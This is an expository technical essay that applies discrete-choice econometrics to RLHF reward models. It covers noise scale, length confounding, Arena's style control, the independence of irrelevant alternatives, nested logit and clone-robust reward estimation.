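$$\sigma\big([r(x,y)+c(x)] - [r(x,y')+c(x)]\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)$$

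The two versions of the model fit every possible comparison equally well, but one scores the good recipe above the good tax explanation and the other scores it far below. So we can't infer which of two answers to different prompts people value more from the difference in their scores. A real reward model gives both answers definite scores, but the gap between them comes from the network's starting weights and how it generalises, not from annotators' choices.

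Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) show in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that comparison data identify the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, provided (among other conditions) that who judges a pair is unrelated to what that person would prefer. If a share $p$ of annotators prefers A to B, A's reward minus B's is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

Economists handle the missing zero with a convention, setting the utility of one option, often staying at home, to zero and measuring the others against it. Anything that adds the same amount to every option's utility drops out of the model. A commuter's income can't affect her choice between car and train by adding equally to the utility of both, but it can by changing how much she minds the fare. Prompts work the same way. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, the best level of conciseness is higher for a summary than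 for a short story, so the type of task matters by changing the value of a feature of the answer.

The missing zero mostly doesn't matter for reinforcement learning, because the language model only chooses among answers to the prompt it was given. Some algorithms remove each prompt's constant by subtracting the average score of several answers to that prompt. Ouyang and colleagues shifted InstructGPT's rewards so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero, but shifting every reward by the same amount doesn't give different prompts a common zero.

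Problems arise when engineers use the scores to compare answers to different prompts. A rule such as "discard any answer that scores below zero" will be arbitrarily strict for some prompts and lenient for others. Building a training set from the highest-scoring answers across all prompts has the same problem. Letting annotators choose "neither" would help, because that option could serve as the zero for each prompt. Even then, a score would measure how much better an answer is than no answer to that question, and going without a soup recipe may matter less than going without tax advice.

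### Choices reveal utility divided by noise

So far the noise has had a fixed spread. Let an annotator's utility from answer A be $V_A + s\,\varepsilon_A$ instead, where $\varepsilon_A$ is standard Gumbel noise and the scale $s$ sets its spread. Dividing everything by $s$ doesn't change which answer she prefers, so

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{V_A - V_B}{s}\right)$$

If two annotators both value A one unit more than B, the one with a noise scale of 1 chooses A 73% of the time, and the one with a noise scale of 2 chooses it 62% of the time, since $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$. But an annotator with a scale of 1 who values A only half a unit more than B would also choose it 62% of the time. Repeating the question a thousand times wouldn't distinguish these last two cases, because it would only measure the 62% more precisely.

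Economists usually set $s$ to 1, so they measure utility in units of noise. (Many call $1/s$ the "scale", so a larger scale in their papers can mean less noise.) Ratios of coefficients don't depend on the value chosen for $s$. If the noise doubled for the commuter who would pay $12 to save an hour, her estimated coefficients on time and cost would both halve, and she would still pay $12.

An arbitrary unit does little harm in RLHF either, as long as it is the same for every prompt. The trained language model depends on $r/\lambda$, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the KL coefficient $\lambda$, which engineers tune by trial and error anyway. The unit matters more if the noise varies between kinds of prompts. Suppose the better answer is better by one unit for both code and poems, but annotators judge code with a noise scale of 1 and poems with a noise scale of 2. The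 fitted gap will be 1 for code and 0.5 for poems. With $\lambda = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds of writing the better answer by 7.4 for code and by only 2.7 for poems, although the true gap is the same.

Mixing the two kinds of annotator on the same prompts also distorts the scores, though less. If they judge in equal numbers, a true difference of 1 produces a fitted difference of 0.74, while a true difference of 4 produces 2.61, which is less than four times 0.74. The answers stay in the right order, but the reward model understates how much better the best ones are.

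### Testing whether two groups differ in tastes or only in noise

In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test of whether two datasets differ in tastes or only in noise. It relies on the fact that extra noise shrinks every coefficient by the same factor. Here are some invented coefficients for three features of an answer:

| Feature of the answer | Experts | Crowd workers with more noise | Crowd workers with different tastes |
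|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a source | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Contains a list | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Is 100 words longer | 0.2 | 0.1 | –0.1 |

Doubling the crowd workers' coefficients in the middle column gives exactly the experts' coefficients. No multiple of the last column gives the experts' coefficients, because the crowd workers in that column dislike the extra words that experts like.

With real data the coefficients are never exactly proportional, so the analyst tests whether the departures are larger than chance would produce. She fits a separate model to each dataset and adds the two log-likelihoods. She then fits one set of coefficients to both datasets, letting the noise in one be a multiple of the noise in the other and trying different multiples to find the best fit. The test statistic is twice the drop in log-likelihood from the separate models to the joint one. With $K$ features,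 the separate models have $2K$ coefficients and the joint model has $K+1$ parameters, so the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom if tastes are the same. For the three features above, a value over 6 would be evidence of different tastes at the usual 5% level. If the test does not reject equal tastes, she can then test whether the noise is equal by forcing the multiple to be 1.

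Engineers could use this test before merging comparisons from two groups of annotators. But with it they could mistake annotators who click without reading for very noisy experts, which would matter a good deal for crowd work. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, simulated 5,000 pairs of samples in which one group had definite tastes and the other chose at random. They found that an analyst could wrongly conclude that the two groups had the same tastes, because the random group's coefficients are all close to zero, and any tastes would produce such coefficients if the noise were large enough. They recommend reporting each group's coefficients after rescaling, which would show that the random group has no detectable preferences.

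### Giving everyone their own noise scale

Researchers can also let noise vary from person to person. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, which came out in print in 2010, gave person $n$ her own scale $s_n$ as well as her own departures from average tastes, $\eta_n$. Her coefficients are

$$\beta_n = \frac{\beta}{s_n} + \gamma\,\eta_n + (1-\gamma)\frac{\eta_n}{s_n}$$

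where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the noise scale also affects her personal tastes. If $\eta_n$ is zero for everyone, people differ only in noise. If $s_n$ is the same for everyone, the model becomes a mixed logit, in which only tastes vary.

Fiebig and colleagues fitted the models to ten surveys, on subjects ranging from medical tests and mobile phones to holidays and pizza delivery. On the two criteria they found most reliable, both of which penalise extra parameters, a model with varying noise beat the standard mixed logit in all ten. It was better at describing people who decide almost entirely on one feature and people who choose almost at random. Varying noise also accounted for more of the improvement in the surveys on medical decisions and phones than in those on pizza, holidays and charge cards. They tentatively suggest that noise varies more when the options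 are complicated. If so, it should vary a lot among people comparing long answers from chatbots.

Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, accept that some people's choices are noisier than others' but argue that these models can't measure the difference. They note that choices identify only the ratio $\beta_n/s_n$. A person with little noise has large coefficients on everything, so if people vary in noise, the sizes of their coefficients rise and fall together. A mixed logit with correlated coefficients can already represent this. Adding a separate random scale changes the shapes that the distribution of $\beta_n/s_n$ can take, and a better fit may only mean that the new shape suits the data.

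They tested this on a Danish survey in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between a faster route and a cheaper one. They fitted models with and without a separate noise scale, using two different distributions for the coefficients on time and cost:

| Distribution of the coefficients | Log-likelihood without separate noise scale | With separate noise scale | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | –9,654.0 | –9,347.3 | 306.7 |
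| Lognormal | –9,326.7 | –9,323.9 | 2.8 |

The gain nearly disappears in the second row because the separate noise scale could not add any new distribution shapes there. Hess and Rose gave the scale a lognormal distribution, and the product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal. The remaining gain is simulation error. The gain in the first row is therefore weaker evidence of varying noise than it appears.

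The choice of interpretation can change estimates substantially. When Hess and Rose attributed all the variation to noise, the estimated value of an hour of travel time was 9 Danish kroner, down from 38 in the simplest model. *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models* (Hess and Train, 2017) likewise concludes that mixed logit already allows for varying noise. The objection also applies to MixDPO, a version of DPO with a random scale.

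I find no gap in this argument, since it is mostly algebra.

The one remaining option is to assume that everyone shares the same tastes. Any difference between people's coefficients must then come from noise, and the data identify how noisy each person's choices are relative to everyone else's. The data contradict this assumption if people's coefficients aren't proportional to each other. But if one person's coefficients are all twice as large as another's, the data can't show whether that person cares twice as much or has half as much noise in their choices. The same question arises in any attempt to add up utility across people.

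### A noise scale for reward models

Hess and Rose exempt models that explain noise by measured traits of the person, such as age or familiarity with the task. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, brought a model of this kind into reward learning, crediting it to Fiebig and colleagues. The probability that an annotator with traits $a$ prefers answer $y$ to $y'$ is

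$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(w(a)\,[r(x,y) - r(x,y')]\big)$$

All annotators share the reward function $r$. The weight $w(a)$, which the paper calls rationality, corresponds to $1/s$ and is a weighted sum of the annotator's traits. Fixing one trait's coefficient at 1 sets the scale of $w$ and $r$; otherwise, one could double $w$ and halve $r$ without changing the predicted choices. The weight can be negative for people who tend to prefer the worse answer. Since a noise scale can't be negative, the model allows for more than differences in noise.

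Fitting $r$ and $w$ together is harder than fitting an ordinary logit because the loss is convex in each when the other is fixed, but not in both at once. Liu and colleagues therefore alternate between small adjustments to the reward function and to the weights. They prove that this converges to the true values if it starts close enough to them, and they derive confidence intervals for the rewards. In simulations with 600 comparisons, the 95% intervals for the parameters contained the true value 95.2% of the time.

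They then fitted the model to 42,306 pairs of answers from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The reward function used 2,048 features from a small language model, and the weights used 38 variables describing the annotators. People aged 55 to 64 had a weight 0.28 higher than the baseline age group, and people somewhat familiar with language models had a weight 0.20 higher than the baseline for familiarity. Fluency in English added only 0.009.

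The reported intervals around these numbers, such as 0.277 to 0.289 for the older group, are probably too narrow because the method treats comparisons as independent. Each person in PRISM supplied about 28 comparisons on average.

It is more doubtful that the weights measure rationality. Hess and Rose warn that differences in taste can show up as differences in noise in a model of this kind. Suppose older annotators value accuracy and warmth equally, while younger ones value accuracy just as much but don't care about warmth. If the shared reward function counts both features equally, younger annotators will often seem to choose the worse answer. The model will then give them roughly half the weight of older ones, as if they were less rational, although they differ only in taste.

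The fitted rewards for individual answers were very uncertain. Liu and colleagues compared two chatbots, Zephyr 7B and Dolly 7B, on 805 prompts, and counted a tie whenever the confidence interval for the difference in reward included zero. Zephyr's win rate was 50.4%, counting ties as half, so it won only six more prompts than it lost. In one tie, the two answers had rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the difference ran from –1.1 to 1.2.

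This uncertainty can help when choosing the best of many answers. Picking the answer with the highest lower bound, instead of the highest estimate, guards against scores that are high by mistake. Liu and colleagues tested this with four selection rules and five numbers of candidates, using a separate reward model as the judge. The cautious version did better in 17 of the 20 comparisons, though usually by only one or two percent. None of these experiments compares the model with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, so they don't show that the noise scale itself improves anything.

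Asking annotators for ratings instead of choices doesn't remove the difficulty. *PEBS* (2026) describes how some annotators compress a 0–100 scale, others stretch it, and others start from a different baseline. Its method estimates each annotator's baseline and stretch, pulling uncertain estimates towards the average. But if one annotator rates two answers 90 and 10 and another rates them 60 and 40, we can't tell from the ratings alone whether the first uses the scale differently or cares more about the difference.

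### When quality travels with length

Car buyers can see a car's styling, but the economist's data include only its price, size and horsepower. Manufacturers charge more for attractive styling, so an economist who sees many people buying expensive cars wrongly concludes that they hardly mind the price. Economists call this problem price endogeneity.

Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes published the standard treatment in 1995. In its simplest version, the market share of car $j$ satisfies

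$$\log(\text{share}_j) - \log(\text{share}_0) = \beta' x_j + \beta_{\text{price}}\,p_j + \xi_j$$

where $\text{share}_0$ is the share of households that buy no new car, $x_j$ lists the measured attributes, and $\xi_j$ is the quality that the economist can't see. An ordinary regression is biased because $p_j$ and $\xi_j$ rise together. The remedy is an instrument, a variable that moves the price but has no direct effect on how much people like the car. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes used the attributes of competing cars, since a manufacturer with close rivals has to charge less. In the simple logit, this changed the price coefficient from about –0.09 to about –0.22. The uncorrected figure implied that manufacturers of about two thirds of the models could have raised revenue just by raising the price, which would be a strange thing for so many firms to overlook.

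A related method, the control function, suits data on individual choices. The economist first predicts price from the instruments and the measured attributes. The unexplained part of the price carries information about unseen quality, so she adds it to the choice model as another attribute. The price coefficient then reflects only the variation in price that came from the instruments.

For chatbots, length can play the role of price. Suppose annotators care only about thoroughness, and each extra 100 words in the training data comes with 0.3 units more of it. A reward model that measures length but not thoroughness will give 100 words a coefficient of about 0.3. In general,

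$$\hat\beta_{\text{length}} \approx \beta_{\text{length}} + \beta_{\text{thorough}} \times \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the extra thoroughness that comes with each unit of length. The formula is exact in a linear regression but only approximate in a logit, because the thoroughness that length doesn't predict adds to the noise and shrinks all the coefficients.

This reward model will predict new choices fairly well if long answers are still thorough. But padding is easier to produce than substance, so during reinforcement learning the language model learns to write longer answers without making them more thorough. A carmaker would make a similar mistake if it relied on the biased price coefficient and raised its prices without improving its cars.

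The two cases differ in that the reward model receives the same text as the annotator, so it could in principle measure everything about the answer that she responds to. Quality is missing only to the extent that the network fails to extract it, and a network that can't check a fact may well use a confident tone as a proxy for accuracy. Better networks should therefore reduce the problem, whereas better software wouldn't help the economist, whose data don't include quality.

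### Style control on the Arena leaderboard

In August 2024 the researchers behind Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began to adjust its ranking of chatbots for style, as described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). They added attributes of the answers to the Bradley–Terry regression:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\big(q_A - q_B + \beta' z\big)$$

Here $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the strengths of the two chatbots, and $z$ measures how their answers differ in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. Each difference is relative to the total for the two answers. Answers of 500 and 520 words thus differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 words differ by 0.33. LMSYS then normalised these measures so that their coefficients are comparable:

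| Attributes in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |
| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Length matters most. Between two equally strong chatbots, an answer that is longer by one normalised unit wins 56% of the time. The table also contains a clear case of omitted-variable bias. The coefficient on lists drops from 0.111 to 0.031 when length is added to the regression. Most of the apparent taste for lists arose because answers with lists tend to be longer.

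The adjustment changed some chatbots' ranks a lot. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The strengths $q$ absorb each chatbot's average quality, which is part of what $\xi$ does in the car market. The length coefficient therefore isn't inflated merely because the best chatbots write the most. But the quality of a single chatbot's answers also varies, and its longer answers may be its better ones. LMSYS acknowledges this, giving the example of a reasoning problem, where a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better.

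If that happens often, style control overcorrects. Suppose a chatbot's answers are one unit longer than its rival's, and it wins 60% of the time. Subtracting 0.249 from its log-odds advantage gives a win rate of 54% at equal length. If half of the length coefficient reflects better content, the correct figure is 57%, and the leaderboard penalises the chatbot for being thorough.

Researchers also disagree about what the adjustment is for. LMSYS describes length as a confounder, which distorts the comparison between chatbots. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which applies a similar correction to an automated benchmark, treats length as an undesirable mediator, meaning a step on the path from the chatbot to the win. The second description seems more accurate, since the chatbot determines how long its answer is. It also makes clear that the correction involves a value judgment. If people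 like long answers for their own sake, a ranking without style control reflects their preferences correctly, while controlling for length estimates which chatbot would win if both wrote equally long answers.

Later versions added more attributes, including emojis and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), by Chen, Chiang and colleagues. Very positive answers did better and neutral ones worse, but length, with a coefficient of 0.238, mattered far more than either. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them. A single coefficient for tone can't capture this, because the effect of tone depends on the prompt. Arena had the same problem with length and formatting. In August 2025, it returned its ranking of chatbots with web search to the plain Bradley–Terry model because style had different effects there, according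 to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

Some attributes that sway voters aren't in the text. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also controls for how long an answer takes to load. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary conversations that it had turned into contests between two randomly drawn chatbots. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and chatbots from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation, and it added a regression term for each effect. A reward model trained on such votes without these terms can't account for these attributes, because its only inputs are the prompt and the answers.

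### Confounding without an instrument

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar approach the same problem through causal inference, the study of what would happen under an intervention. They treat a pair of answers as a treatment and the annotator's choice as the outcome, and ask what she would have chosen if the answers had been different, for example shorter.

One of their experiments shows how hard it is to separate attributes that usually occur together. They used a dataset that rates each answer for truthfulness and for following instructions, and simulated annotators who gave the first a weight of one quarter and the second a weight of three quarters. They trained reward models on the text and the simulated choices, varying the correlation between the two attributes, and then tested them on new answers. Some of the test sets had the same correlation as the training data, and in others it was negative:

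| Correlation in the training data | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

An engineer who looked only at the middle column would hardly notice a problem. The third row is the realistic one, because the correlation in the full dataset is 0.63. A reward model fitted to limited data can't separate the two attributes' effects on the annotator's approval. Unlimited data would solve this particular problem, since the attributes are never perfectly correlated.

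More data doesn't help when the annotator's circumstances affect both the question and the choice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask technical questions, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. A reward model trained on everyone's choices would learn to score jargon highly on technical questions, and a layperson who asked one would get an answer written for a doctor. This problem can arise whenever people judge answers to their own prompts, as visitors to Arena do.

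They simulated an extreme version with two groups of annotators, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness. When each group saw only its own kind of prompt, the reward models predicted its choices on the other kind with less than 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Accuracy improved when the training data included some prompts of the other kind for each group, and improved further with a network designed to ignore features that reveal the annotator's group. But the reward model in the simulation received each annotator's objective as an input, and real datasets rarely record that.

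An economist would look for an instrument instead, but there doesn't seem to be a good one for length. The instruments from the car market have no counterpart on Arena, because a chatbot writes its answer without any information about its rival, so the rival's attributes can't affect the answer's length. An instrument must also affect choices only through length. Engineers could randomly tell a chatbot to write briefly or at length, but the instruction would also change what the answer includes. A random word limit would cut some answers off in the middle. Extra words always add either content or padding, and annotators notice both.

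Formatting is easier to study because a website can randomly show the same words with or without headers and bold type, which removes the need for an instrument. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials on both length and formatting, but the work on tone the following year still used observational data. A trial on length would probably have to test several ways of making an answer longer, such as adding an example, repeating the main point or listing exceptions, and estimate a separate effect for each.

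## Near-duplicate answers and the independence of irrelevant alternatives

If we divide the conditional logit's probability for one option by its probability for another, the sum in the denominator cancels:

$$\frac{P_i}{P_j} = \frac{e^{V_i}/\sum_k e^{V_k}}{e^{V_j}/\sum_k e^{V_k}} = e^{V_i - V_j}$$

The odds between $i$ and $j$ therefore don't depend on the other options. Economists call this property, which Luce took as his axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If annotators choose A over B two to one when they see only those answers, they must still choose A twice as often as B however many other answers they see. This is convenient because engineers can learn about an enormous set of possible answers by showing annotators two at a time. But the property fails when some options are nearly the same.

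### Red buses and blue buses

The economist Gerard Debreu pointed this out in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. Suppose a listener picks a recording of a Debussy quartet over a recording of a Beethoven symphony 60% of the time. We then add a second recording of the same symphony, by the same orchestra under another conductor, which the listener likes exactly as much as the first. Under IIA, the odds of Debussy against each Beethoven recording stay at 3 to 2, so the probability that the listener picks Debussy falls to 3/7, or about 43%. The listener would now pick Beethoven more often than Debussy, only because a second version of the symphony is available.

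Economists usually illustrate this problem with buses. In Bierlaire's *Nested logit models*, the car and the bus take equally long, and travel time is all that matters in the systematic utility, so a logit predicts that half of commuters will drive. If some of the buses are red and the others blue, and the analyst counts them as two options, the logit predicts one third each for the car, the red bus and the blue bus. The car's share falls from 50% to 33% even though the buses differ only in colour. A sensible forecast would be one half for the car and one quarter for each colour of bus.

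The mistake comes from assuming independent noise. If a commuter dislikes crowds or has a bus stop outside her door, this affects her utility from both colours equally. The logit instead gives each colour its own draw of noise, so she has two chances of a high draw. With Gumbel noise, the better of two options with the same average utility is worth $\log 2$, or 0.69, more on average than either alone. This imaginary gain also inflates estimates of how much people benefit from having more options.

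### Letting similar options share their noise

The standard repair is the nested logit, which Moshe Ben-Akiva introduced for travel demand in 1973 and McFadden extended in 1978 to the choice of where to live, according to *Learning Structure in Nested Logit Models* (2020). The analyst sorts the options into groups called nests. Options in the same nest have correlated noise, and options in different nests have independent noise. The probability of choosing option $j$ from nest $B$ is

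$$P_j = \frac{e^{V_j/\mu}}{\sum_{i \in B} e^{V_i/\mu}} \times \frac{e^{\mu I_B}}{\sum_{C} e^{\mu I_C}}, \qquad I_B = \log\sum_{i\in B} e^{V_i/\mu}$$

The first fraction is the probability of choosing $j$ from within its nest, and the second is the probability of choosing that nest. The number $\mu$, between 0 and 1, determines how similar the options in a nest are. The correlation between their noise is $1-\mu^2$. With the two buses in one nest and the car in another, the forecast moves from the logit's answer to the sensible one as $\mu$ falls:

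| $\mu$ | Correlation of the buses' noise | Car | Each bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 41% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 48% | 26% |
| Near 0 | Near 1 | 50% | 25% |

*Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021) explains that IIA still holds within a nest. A green bus would therefore take passengers from the red and blue buses in equal proportion. The paper also notes that applied researchers usually restrict $\mu$ to 1 or less, which guarantees that the model is consistent with people maximising a random utility.

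Choosing the nests is difficult. Ten options can be sorted into groups in 115,975 ways, and *Learning Structure in Nested Logit Models* describes trying them all as infeasible. Chatbot answers add a further difficulty because they don't come from a fixed list. A mixed logit, in which taste coefficients vary across people, avoids this problem because options with similar features automatically get similar draws.

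### What the property means for pairs

Annotators usually see only two answers, so IIA can't fail in the way it does with buses. Instead, it restricts how the probabilities for three pairs fit together, because the log-odds have to add up:

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ C)}{P(C \succ A)} = \log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} + \log\frac{P(B \succ C)}{P(C \succ B)}$$

If A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, then A must beat C 77% of the time.

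Near-duplicates can break this rule too. Suppose answer A contains a typo, A+ is the same answer with the typo corrected, and B takes a different approach to the question. Annotators prefer A+ to A 95% of the time and split evenly between A and B. The rule implies that A+ beats B 95% of the time. But people who prefer B's approach won't change their minds over a typo, so the true figure might be 51%. If engineers collect equal numbers of all three comparisons, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores are 0.69 for A+, 0 for B and –0.65 for A. The reward model predicts that A+ beats B 67% of the time and that A beats B 34% of the time. More data wouldn't help, because no set of scores can reproduce all three preference rates.

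A nested logit reproduces them exactly. The log-odds between two answers in the same nest are the difference in their utilities divided by $\mu$, while the log-odds between answers in different nests are the undivided difference. Here the utility of A+ is 0.04 higher than that of A, and $\mu$ is 0.014. Pairwise comparisons can therefore show that two answers are similar, because people choose between them more decisively than their results against other answers would suggest. An engineer could look for this by having annotators compare all three pairs in a sample of triples. Typical reward-model data can't show it, because each answer appears in only one comparison.

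### When annotators choose from more than two answers

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) were early to apply Debreu's objection to chatbots, in *RLHF and IIA*. In their example, a language model guesses a person's favourite pet. Half the population prefers dogs, so half choose "dog" when offered "dog" and "cat". If we add "feline", a logit predicts that only a third will choose "dog". They conclude that people's preferences over texts don't satisfy IIA, because almost any text has other versions that mean the same thing.

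They then show how this can reverse what a language model learns. Suppose 60% of people like one kind of message and 40% like another, and nobody cares which message of their favourite kind they get. Annotators choose among two messages of the popular kind and one of the other kind. The 60% split evenly between their two, so the three messages get 30%, 30% and 40% of the choices. A conditional logit fitted to these choices gives the less popular kind a reward higher by $\log(0.4/0.3)$, or 0.29, and RLHF trains the language model to write that kind. If annotators had seen one message of each kind, the popular kind's reward would have been higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41.

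Among questions that include both kinds of message, the popular kind ends up with the lower reward whenever its share of the choices is smaller than its share of the messages shown. When annotators choose between two messages, the popular kind is always half of those shown, so it gets the higher reward if most annotators prefer it. Suppose instead that annotators choose from four messages, and the language model that writes them produces the popular kind 80% of the time. Then the popular kind makes up 66% of the messages in those questions, so it gets the lower reward even if 60% of annotators prefer it. A language model that already writes what most people want makes this failure more likely. DPO fails under the same condition.

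Xu and colleagues also trained real reward models on answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, who wanted a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. When the annotators chose between one answer of each type, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When they chose among one short answer and three informative ones, the model's accuracy fell below 50%, even though they still chose an informative answer about 70% of the time. If three informative answers split 70% of the choices evenly, each gets about 23%, which is less than the short answer's 30%. The published results cover a single prompt, though Xu and colleagues report similar results for others. They also chose the mix of one short answer and three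 informative ones themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how much the problem matters in ordinary training data.

InstructGPT's annotators ranked up to nine answers at a time, but splitting the rankings into pairs protects against this problem. If people in the 60–40 example rank all three messages, the pairs give the correct difference of 0.41. The rank-ordered logit, which econometricians would normally recommend, assumes IIA at each stage of the ranking. As a result, it gives 0.69 and predicts that 67% of people prefer the popular kind, rather than 60%.

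Some training methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning, for example, treats the language model's probability of writing a message as the measure of how much people like it. Suppose there are 10 possible messages of the popular kind and 100 of the other. To match the 60–40 choices, the model has to write each popular message 1.5 times as often as each unpopular one. It then writes the popular kind only 15/115, or 13%, of the time. There are more ways to phrase a long answer than a short one, so Xu and colleagues expect this method to favour long answers. DPO doesn't have this problem with pairs because it divides each message's probability by its probability under the starting model, which is already spread over the different phrasings.

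### Duplicates in the training data

Even an ordinary reward model fitted to pairs of answers can be sensitive to duplicates if annotators' tastes differ. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that duplicates are common because a language model's answers tend to cluster around a few ideas, each with many paraphrases. The number of paraphrases in the data depends on how engineers sampled and filtered the answers, as well as on what people like.

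Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turn this concern into a formal requirement. They measure how similar two answers are by the distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the texts, and they assume that each annotator's utility changes only gradually with this distance. An approximate clone is an answer very close to an existing one. A method for fitting rewards is robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance $\delta$, there is a distance $\varepsilon$ such that adding an answer within $\varepsilon$ of an existing one has two results:

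- The new answer and the one it resembles get rewards within $\delta$ of each other.
- No existing answer's reward changes by more than $\delta$.

The definition assumes enough data to know how often each answer beats each other answer.

Standard Bradley–Terry fitting fails this test, even for exact copies. The fitted model has to match each feature's total over the chosen answers. If every answer has its own score, this means matching each answer's number of wins, so the scores rank answers by their average win rate against the other answers in the data. Adding duplicates changes that set of other answers and can therefore change the ranking.

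Procaccia and colleagues prove the failure with three groups of annotators. Of all annotators, 40% rank the answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, 30% rank them Z, X, Y, and 30% rank them Y, Z, X. Each step down a ranking lowers utility by 2.3. X usually beats Y, and Y usually beats Z, but Z beats X 55% of the time. Adding a copy of Z changes the average win rates, which count each answer as tying with itself:

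| Answer | Average win rate | After adding a copy of Z |
|---|---|---|
| X | 53% | 51% |
| Y | 50% | 53% |
| Z | 47% | 48% |

Y overtakes X, even though nobody's preferences have changed, because Y does well against Z and is now also compared with a copy of Z. If all annotators had the same utilities, the Bradley–Terry model would be correct and the copy would make almost no difference.

Their remedy is to give less weight to answers that resemble others. The weight $w(y)$ is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to $y$ than to any other answer in the data. The method then minimises

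$$-\sum_{y \neq y'} w(y)\,w(y')\,P(y \succ y')\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) + \frac{c}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

where the last term is a penalty on large scores, with strength $c$, that guarantees a unique solution. For example, imagine that the space of answers is a square, with answers at three of its corners. Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A near-copy of the third answer, a tenth of a side away, shares that answer's territory. The first two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third answer and its copy have 0.42 between them. If Z and its copy split Z's weight in the same way, X, Y and Z return to their original win rates of 53%, 50% and 47%.

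Procaccia and colleagues prove that this estimator is robust to approximate clones. They also tested it on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, using a language model to simulate annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. When they added near-duplicates, art replaced romance as the topic with the highest standard reward, while the weighted rewards barely changed. They say the experiment doesn't show how common clones are in practice, and that ordinary descriptions of Paris may not divide as neatly by topic as these did.

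Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on the measure of distance. "Take one tablet" and "take ten tablets" may have similar embeddings, but no patient should be indifferent between them. The weights also depend on how one defines the space of possible answers. The Paris experiment used a cube with one dimension for each number in the embedding. Most points in such a cube don't correspond to any real text, though other choices of space gave similar results.

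The weighted estimator is also a more limited fix than nested logit. It changes how much each comparison counts, but people in the model still choose according to Bradley–Terry. In the example with the typo, halving the weights of A and A+ would lower the predicted win rate of A+ against B from 67% to 62%, but the true rate is 51%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only duplicates that people are nearly indifferent between. But annotators can have a clear preference between two almost identical answers, and then the reward model exaggerates the importance of that preference.

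### Arrow's condition of the same name

Xu and colleagues object that RLHF assumes IIA, while Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, object that RLHF violates it. Both are right, because they use the term for different properties. Xu and colleagues mean Luce's property, which is about how choice probabilities change when the set of options changes. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues mean Kenneth Arrow's condition from voting theory, which requires a group's choice between two options to depend only on how its members rank those two.

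In Maura-Rivero and colleagues' example, three of five people prefer blue to red and the other two prefer red to blue, so a reward model trained on these comparisons favours blue. When green is added, the three rank the colours blue, red, green, and the two rank them red, green, blue. Across all pairwise comparisons, red wins 7, blue wins 6 and green wins 2. The reward model now favours red, although nobody has changed their preference between red and blue.

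They confirmed this by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons with no KL penalty. With two colours, the model learned to answer "blue" almost every time, and with three it learned to answer "red".

Strictly speaking, Arrow's condition applies when the options stay fixed and people change how they rank options other than the two being compared. RLHF violates it too. If the two people who like red best move green from second place to last, blue has 8 wins and red still has 7, so blue ranks first.

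A reward model can satisfy Luce's property and still violate Arrow's condition because the two apply at different stages. Once the scores are fixed, the odds between two answers depend only on those two scores, as Luce's property requires. But the scores depend on which other answers were in the training data and how people ranked them. With enough data, the other answers would make no difference if people chose according to one shared set of Bradley–Terry utilities. Both problems therefore arise from fitting a model with Luce's property to people whose choices don't satisfy it.

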